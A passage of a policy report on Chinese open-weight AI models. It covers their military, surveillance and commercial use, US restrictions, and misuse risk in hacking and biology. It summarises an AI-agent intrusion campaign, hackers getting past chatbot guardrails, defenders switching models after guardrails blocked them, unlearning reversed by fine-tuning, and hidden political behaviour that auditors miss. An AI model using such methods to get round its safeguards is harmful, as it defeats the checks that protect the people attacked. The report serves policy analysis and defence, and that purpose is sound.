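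By 2025 the PLA was asking for Chinese models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, examined notices on a PLA-run procurement website. Over six months they found dozens in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The website publishes about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny part of what the armed forces buy. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that builds its computers mainly around Huawei's chips.

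Researchers at military institutions favour DeepSeek because it runs on Chinese chips and needs relatively little computing power. A drone may be unable to reach a distant data centre while an enemy is jamming its radio, so the PLA wants models that run on the drone itself. But some of this research is confused about the models' size. One paper recommends DeepSeek for drones because it is small. Experts at an army academy, as Cheung and Lau summarise them, consider R1 too big for small autonomous vehicles and V3 more compact. The full versions of R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, and neither would fit on a small drone. The experts also warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

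Military intelligence is another use. The PLA's intelligence tools very likely draw on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*. In December 2024 a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a model with reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite images, though the application is only evidence of what the institute would like to build. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* concludes that the PLA seems ready to use AI to expand surveillance greatly and to spread deepfakes more systematically.

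The police are further behind. Cheung and Lau found that officers mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents, although pilot projects used it to analyse surveillance video and combine case files. According to VOA (2025), three Chinese security companies announced in early 2025 that they were adding DeepSeek to their products, and one of them, NetEase, made clear that this would improve censorship and surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that many local governments lack the compute and electricity to go much further.

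*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the broadest account of AI in Chinese repression, based on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. AI now carries out much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds, though companies still hire people for the political judgement that software lacks. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies, which must by law censor their own platforms. Officials are also pressing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences.

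### What they would have lacked

The Chinese government could probably get DeepSeek's weights even if they weren't published, because China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the state (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*). Publication mainly saves officials trouble, since a contractor like 100 Trust can build on DeepSeek without negotiating with the company, and rival contractors can compete for the same job with the same model. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private, the PLA would probably still have similar tools today, but would have got them later and at greater expense.

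Openness has a drawback for the PLA too, because foreign engineers can download the same model and look for inputs that make it fail. Some Chinese military analysts worry about this kind of manipulation.

Llama was probably already replaceable when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024, since Alibaba had published Qwen-14B, a model of about the same size, in September 2023. Meta may have helped China more indirectly, through the Chinese laboratories that borrowed Llama's architecture for their own models.

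The PLA has used closed models too. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers widely used distillation, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

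These models were old and fairly weak, and a distilled model acquires only some of the original's abilities. The researchers also needed a second model that they could keep on their own machines and train on the answers. Downloading published weights is the easiest way to get one, although an army could train a small model itself.

Published models aren't good enough for some kinds of surveillance. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government wants to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, including among speakers abroad. DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot do this well because such small languages offer little profit, so the government is paying for special models. Its developers might start from published weights, but the main constraints seem to be money and text in those languages.

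Dictatorships without an AI industry probably have more to gain from open models than China does. They can't give DeepSeek orders, and OpenAI can refuse to serve them. China, the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, would sell some of them a finished system, but the supplier could then raise the price or cut them off. A government that downloads a model's weights needs only chips and some competent engineers to run it, which gives its secret police the same independence from suppliers that other users get.

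### How many people rely on Chinese models

China can also benefit from open models that its government never uses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that when foreigners adopt Chinese AI widely, the Communist Party gains leverage even if officials in Beijing do nothing. The amount of leverage depends on how many people use the models and how easily they could stop using them.

Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. These figures closely resemble OpenRouter's published figures for its own traffic, so they may not describe AI use in general. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* uses OpenRouter's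 data to call DeepSeek the most-used AI in the world, with 27% of the market.

OpenRouter's figures make Chinese models look more popular than they are. Its customers are mostly developers who compare models and care about price, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. On the other hand, nobody outside a company can count what it runs on its own servers. Downloads and adaptations are another rough guide. Developers have published more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Many of these may have hardly any users.

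The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, and published their findings on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from three companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.
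- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

All three told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word fragment, the unit by which companies bill for AI) when customers buy them as a service. This is the most extreme comparison, and the committees did not calculate a company's cost of running an open model itself. Airbnb valued the freedom to modify the models.

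The committees concluded that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, which makes the first conclusion difficult to prove. Three technology companies cannot represent the whole economy, especially if the committees picked them because they were known to use Chinese models. Still, Airbnb and DoorDash are large companies that can afford American models, so their choice of Chinese ones for part of their work is significant.

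Foreign governments and national champions have also built on Chinese open models. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek's V3. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Qwen. Countries often support such projects to have AI of their own, but a project that starts from Chinese weights needs newer ones, from China or elsewhere, to keep up. Sea-Lion's developers have already shown that they can switch, since they used models from Meta and Google before Qwen.

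### Why Beijing allows it

China's government is concerned with control, yet it lets companies publish models it cannot recall. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage "open source and openness". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risks. Xi's second point was that AI must remain secure and controllable, and Xi closed by calling for better protection against losing control of it. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed.

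Releasing open models has served China well so far. It showed the world, and probably many Chinese officials, that the country was not as far behind as they had thought. Foreigners who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services, and start-ups that publish good models attract investors and staff. Openness also helps companies that are short of chips, such as Moonshot, because foreign providers can run the models for customers on their own hardware.

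The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open weights help China's own chipmakers and carry Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. In July 2025, China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Countries that already run Chinese models might be more willing to follow rules agreed there. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says that China's domestic policy puts productivity in factories and other industries ahead of building AI that matches the human mind. Open weights suit that aim because manufacturers can adapt them to their own machines.

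The House committees see a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They point out that the State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" to be built, and that state investors and subsidised compute keep loss-making developers in business. They also cite researchers at a state academy who described the approach as cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would create lasting dependence. This is some evidence that people close to the Chinese state see dependence as a goal, but weaker evidence that companies release open models for that reason, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have plenty of commercial reasons to do so.

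Many supporters of open weights hope that published models will weaken authoritarian governments at home. Webster doubts that Chinese officials are worried about this. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check their identity and monitor what they post. The most capable models need expensive hardware, and their weights already contain some censorship. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle, because useful models now run on a laptop. But a dissident who uses one still has to distribute what it writes, and the platforms can trace that.

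Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown, and events since August support this. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. The ban was still a proposal in November.

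A developer can't easily publish weights only inside China, so if the final rule treats putting weights on a public website as an export, it could stop Chinese companies from publishing any model that officials judge world-leading. Foreigners would then get fewer Chinese models as those models improved. The effect would depend largely on who defines "world-leading." K3 trailed the best American models at its launch, so a strict definition might exempt it, but a definition that covered the best open-weight models would not.

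Companies have already become more careful. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson connect this with the proposed ban, but Alibaba had also withheld the weights of an earlier flagship, Qwen3 Max. It may simply have wanted customers to pay for its best model.

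### If the new weights stopped coming

Suppose an American travel company answers customers' questions with K3. It runs the model on rented servers in Virginia, has fine-tuned it on thousands of past conversations, and spends $20,000 a month. Then Beijing bans Chinese companies from publishing new weights.

The next morning, the company still has the model, its own fine-tuned version and the conversations it trained on, and its servers cost the same. Beijing can't switch the model off or see what customers ask. But a company using Moonshot's own servers, or Alibaba's unpublished flagship model, could lose its service that day if the ban covered foreign customers.

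If the supply stopped, the travel company would lose access to K3's successor. If K3 was six months behind the best closed models at that point, it would be eighteen months behind a year later. That might not matter much for questions about refunds, but it would matter a great deal to Anysphere, whose customers can compare its programming model with the latest one from Anthropic or OpenAI. Moonshot would also stop correcting the model's mistakes, although the travel company could fix some of them with further fine-tuning or its own filters.

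Eventually the company would probably switch. In the worst case, at 30 times the price, its bill would rise from $20,000 to $600,000 a month, but it could choose a cheaper closed model for easy questions, or an American open-weight one. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, but it could reuse its old conversations for both. If it rented K3 from a hosting company instead of running the model itself, it might have to switch sooner, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could expire.

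This gives Beijing leverage, but it works slowly, and Beijing could use it fully only once, because a customer who has switched to an American model has little reason to come back. A threat to withhold new weights would be most effective if nobody else published anything comparable.

American companies are starting to prepare to do without Chinese models. Anysphere, for example, told the House committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, makes its own models, called Grok.

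### American limits on Chinese models

The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress first heard in 2012 that this equipment was dangerous, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI could be worse, because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product without telling anyone where it came from.

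They are right that models are harder to trace than telecoms equipment, but they estimate that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the equipment took years. A company also doesn't need Moonshot to keep K3 running in the way that operators need Huawei to maintain their equipment. An article on Lawfare questions whether Washington is interpreting the telecoms comparison correctly, and predicts that countries will deliberately avoid relying on a single supplier. That is easier with models than with radio masts, because the same program can send one request to Qwen and the next to Claude.

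The US government had already begun to restrict DeepSeek. A defence budget bill in December 2025 required its models to be removed from the Pentagon's systems within 30 days, and an order made public in October 2026 barred it from civilian federal agencies. The committees want to extend these restrictions to all Chinese models and to contractors' work for the government. They also want to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. To enforce these rules, they want systematic tests of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

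Supporters argue that companies won't protect themselves. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities always ignore security when something is cheaper. But DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that the files are genuine and adds several layers of safeguards. Uren calls the committees' discussion of security "handwavy" because they mostly warn that ordinary tests might miss something, which is true of every model.

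The warning deserves more weight than Uren gives it. Naseh and colleagues showed that a developer can easily hide political behaviour in a model and that auditors struggle to find it. A Chinese developer also has less freedom to refuse its government than an American one. These risks justify paying more for another model in a power station's control system, but not in an app that estimates food delivery times.

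A ban that also covered private companies would be harder to justify. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that such a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and compares it with America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. American drivers pay more and have less choice, while Chinese cars are taking over markets elsewhere. The comparison works well for prices but less well for security, since much of the argument about models concerns hidden flaws and leverage. Brookings dismisses such fears as having little or no evidence.

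CNAS opposes a ban but urges Washington to gather more evidence on the risks and to act directly against Chinese developers. The Commerce Department moved in that direction in November 2026 with a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. If such measures work, Chinese open-weight models will improve more slowly, and so will the products that Airbnb, DoorDash and many others build on them.

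### An American alternative

Companies chose Chinese models because they lacked a competitive American alternative, and restrictions alone don't provide one. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published American open-weight models, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. The House committees agree that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price customers want, and their most ambitious proposal is a national initiative to build one.

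The government would give qualified American developers access to public compute and shared facilities for testing. Federal agencies would buy their models, so developers could count on some customers. The committees also want developers to have lawful access to the outputs of American frontier models for training. This would in effect be licensed distillation, and Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. A competitor that publishes a cheap imitation of Claude would threaten Anthropic's business wherever it was based.

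Congress was already considering a narrower bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). When Meta published its open-weight model Muse Glimmer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that American laboratories face restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not, and asked the government to reduce them. Looser rules would cost the government little, but they might hurt the writers and publishers whose work was used to train the models.

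If the proposal led to an American open-weight model, the PLA could download it as easily as it downloaded Llama. A model about as good as the best Chinese open-weight one would give the PLA little that it lacks, but could win back customers like Airbnb if it were cheap enough. A much better model would help the PLA as well as helping to win back customers. Licensed distillation makes a much better model more likely, because it is meant to transfer abilities from closed American models to published weights.

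The initiative could therefore aim only to match the best Chinese open-weight models, well short of the American frontier. That would be enough to weaken any threat from Beijing to withhold new weights, because the travel company in Virginia could switch to another model at a similar price. Public compute and federal purchasing might achieve this without access to Claude or GPT. But the government would have to keep paying for new models as Chinese companies released better ones, for as long as it wanted to maintain the alternative.

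## Whether open release spreads dangerous capabilities

An American open-weight model good enough to replace K3 would also be available to criminals and terrorists. How much that matters depends on what they can already do without it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a published model is the danger it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its framework for judging open models on this idea. If a terrorist uses a model to get information about a virus, and the same information is on Wikipedia, publishing the model has added no danger, even if the answer sounds alarming.

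The framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then assesses the risk that would exist without open models and how well existing defences handle it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

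Whether open release spreads dangerous capabilities depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in February 2024, when open models were far weaker than they are now. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find such flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models let amateurs make on a laptop with no developer to stop them.

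The answer also depends on what a new release is compared with. Closed models are not perfectly safe. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts told the New York Times in April 2026 that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. Compared with the best open model already online, nearly every new release looks harmless, which was the objection to OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework cannot settle whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and covers only risks that people have already thought of.

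In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, adapted the idea for developers. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a release that would surpass the best closed models, standard tests for one that would match them, and lighter checks for one well behind. It also recommends that developers test the most dangerous version an expert could make from the weights. Most criminals could not make that version, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

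Developers still often publish figures for the unmodified model. The start-up Reflection, for example, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its first open-weight model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. This figure is useful to a company building a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do after someone has fine-tuned it to comply.

### Testing Kimi K3

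Moonshot launched K3 on its own servers eleven days before it published the weights. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well the model could attack computers. They published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them on 12 August.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on websites. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

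| | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into full code execution | Average step reached in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models (average) | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

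A real network would usually be harder to attack. The simulated one has no security staff or defensive software, an attacker loses nothing by setting off alarms, and its designers included a route that works. The success rate is also uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But attackers can try more than once. If the true rate were 10%, ten independent attempts would give them about a 65% chance of at least one success. At a real company each failure might alert somebody, so attackers would do better to spread their attempts over many companies.

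K3 was clearly more dangerous than GLM-5.2, which in June had been the best open-weight model at hacking. The comparison with American models is harder to interpret, because AISI and CAISI switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. A criminal who signs up for Claude or GPT would face those safeguards. K3 could therefore be much weaker than the American models and still be more useful to that criminal, but the tests did not measure usefulness with the safeguards on.

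The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this might explain K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so Moonshot would have had few answers about attacks to copy. This is speculative, but if right, safeguards on closed models also limit which abilities spread to open models.

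### What hackers and defenders have done

Hackers may prefer a cheaper open model to the strongest one. As of August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap, fairly capable and had weak safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 found that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, though it could not always tell which model they had used.

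The largest known case began on 17 October 2026. Over 11 days, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) explains that the group used a program called ARTEX, which lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. The group mostly used DeepSeek as the model. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in for important decisions.

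CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations, and estimated that they had broken into about 140. Its head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The techniques were familiar. At a Greek government body, for instance, the hackers used keys that had leaked in 2022 and that probably nobody had changed since. DeepSeek helped the group mainly by letting one operator exploit ordinary carelessness at many organisations at once.

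It is less clear how much the hackers gained from DeepSeek's openness. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. DeepSeek also sells access to its models on its own servers. If the hackers used that service, withholding the weights would not have stopped them, and the main problem was DeepSeek's weak safeguards. If they ran the weights themselves, DeepSeek could not have cut them off.

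Strong safeguards on closed models seem to deter some hackers. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security company TeamT5, said that hackers badly want Western models but must work much harder to get around their guardrails. Some get past the guardrails, or ask questions that look innocent. CyCraft, another security company, found that a Chinese seller of hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

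Hugging Face used an open model to respond to July's attack by a closed one. It did not know at first which model had attacked it, but OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. The security team switched to GLM-5.2, the open model, after guardrails blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the team worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

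This is good evidence that open models help defenders, but Hugging Face itself wrote that it was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve the same problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already give some vetted users access to advanced abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But a small company attacked at a weekend may not have thought to apply beforehand.

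For now, attackers probably gain more from cheap open models than defenders do. Vapor Panda needed only one old weakness at each target and no permission to start. Hugging Face, by contrast, used its open model to understand a break-in that had already happened. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, although some of the rise may reflect better detection. But defenders have a lasting advantage that could eventually matter more. They have full access to their own code and machines, so they can use the same models to find weaknesses before anyone attacks.

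### A few months to prepare

Closed models usually reach a given level of hacking ability first, and AISI estimates that open models follow four to seven months later. In that time, software companies can use closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before everyone can download an open model that finds the same flaws. Anthropic tried to help them do this in April 2026 by limiting its Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive work.

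Finding a flaw early does little good until customers install the repair. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a hospital's booking software in May, the manufacturer issues a repair in July, and a published model that can find the same flaw appears in October. A hospital that installs the repair in July is already safe from that flaw by then, but one that waits until December is exposed for two months to anyone who downloads the model.

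The hospital may be in danger even sooner, because a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88% of attacks in the first half of the year on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. Its researchers also think frontier models are probably increasing the number of disclosed flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. Defenders may therefore have months to find flaws but only a couple of days to install some of the repairs.

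Organisations that now update their software every few months will have to install updates almost as soon as they are released, and replace machines that no longer receive them. They also need to change old passwords and keys, a step that would have stopped Vapor Panda at the Greek government body. Hugging Face advises them to choose and test a model for investigating attacks before they need it. Governments can do some of this work themselves. In an executive order signed in June, President Trump told federal agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

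A developer that plans to publish its weights can also give defenders a head start. Before Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it let vetted security partners test the model, then gradually opened access on its servers. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. These steps took Z.AI some time but did not require it to keep the model closed.

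### Biology

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that nobody had yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. The evidence on the risk comes mostly from experiments that measure "uplift", or how much better people do with AI than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which found that access to AI gave novices little help. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half had only the internet, and the others could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

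People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI making no difference or more than doubling the chance of success, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

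SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research organisation RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave them wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so it may be wrong to conclude that laboratory skill comes only from practice and that better models won't change this.

AI already helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices, 10 from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices,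 because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

On a test of practical problems in virology, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently left much of the models' ability unused.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies from 2023 onwards. The 2024 controlled trials it lists found no significant uplift, but a later trial found uplift of 1.70 times for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for the stronger Claude Opus 4. The studies set different tasks, so the figures do not form a trend, but they give some reason to expect that better models will help more.

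These experiments tested closed models, but the results are also relevant to open ones. Hong and colleagues' participants used models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, which made them similar to published models whose safeguards have been removed. Small open-weight models have since caught up with closed models from the autumn of 2025 on general benchmarks. The laboratory trial is therefore a rough guide to how much published models could already help a novice, and it probably understates what the best of them can do now.

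The marginal risk also depends on how well closed developers keep terrorists from using their models. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in July 2026 that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as well as DeepSeek, and that they used AI to design explosive devices and for propaganda, The Irish Times reported. Closed developers' rules did not prevent this use, but those developers can at least monitor accounts and close them.

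A lag of a few months helps defenders much less in biology than in computer security because vaccines can take years. Governments can still use the lag to make materials harder to obtain and outbreaks easier to detect. The United States, for example, has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have cautiously praised. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

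Checks on DNA orders work regardless of which model a terrorist uses. This matters because specialised biological models are a concern as well as large language models. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such biological models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. These models can be fairly small, so many more groups could train one than could train a K3. Keeping the largest language models private would not restrict access to these biological models.

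The case for withholding models is thus stronger in biology than in computer security, even though the evidence of harm is much weaker. Hackers already use open models every week, but most of the damage so far has come from weaknesses that defenders know how to fix. Nobody has shown that an open model would let a novice make a dangerous virus, but if a model did, governments would have few quick ways to respond.

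### Making weights safer

Unlearning, a method meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has not proved much more durable than training the model to refuse. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have recovered it by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot bring back what a model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore dangerous abilities far better than models corrected after training, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks.

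Filtering has limits, though. A user who finds the missing documents can still give them to the model and ask it to work with them, and a determined user could fine-tune the model on them. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biological weapons, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

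Modular training might avoid some of these problems. The developer trains the model so that selected abilities sit in separate parts, then withholds those parts and publishes the rest. Vetted researchers or security teams could use the full model while the public downloaded the reduced one. Anthropic's alignment blog published work on this in July 2026, but researchers have demonstrated it only on small models. The approach would also bring back the need to keep some weights secret, because anyone who stole the withheld parts could publish them.

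Chinese developers have begun to hold back some of their models' abilities. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba have released models with weaker hacking abilities, while Ding and Anderson report that all three companies' models improved at defensive work. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

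The change will take time to affect hackers, because they can keep using K3 and DeepSeek's older models. It matters most for abilities that no published model has yet, such as turning flaws in Chrome into full code execution. It could also make future open models less useful to defenders. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it would examine real attack commands, and a model that has learned little about attacks may be worse at recognising them.

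### Testing before release

In the United States, tests before release are voluntary. President Trump's June order set up a programme in which companies can submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that White House officials told leading AI companies on 4 August that the programme would not include open-weight models, including those from China. The decision was a setback for Amodei's proposal of mandatory tests.

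The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because the programme covers models that a developer can correct or withdraw but not those that nobody can recall. But Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open models, and that a system of regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Washington also has little power to make Moonshot submit a model, so covering open weights might in practice have burdened only American developers.

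The exemption doesn't prevent CAISI from testing open models, because CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test published weights. CAISI and AISI were able to report on K3 four days before its weights were published because Moonshot had already put the model on its own servers. The institutes warned defenders that K3's safeguards would not stop an attack, but neither could make Moonshot delay publication.

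Such tests would have no force over Chinese models without an agreement with China. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are unusually well suited to one, because each country can check the other's models without trusting the developer. They suggest starting with a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, which could later agree on standards for high-risk models. The checks would be reliable only if both governments tested what a model can do after fine-tuning, and would prevent harm only if done before publication. A Chinese developer would then have to give American testers its unreleased weights, or the United States would have to trust Chinese testers to apply the same standard.

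## How far open and Chinese models trail the leading companies

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In 2026, estimates of this lag ranged from a couple of weeks to ten months, mostly because people used different tests and converted scores into months in different ways.

### From scores to months

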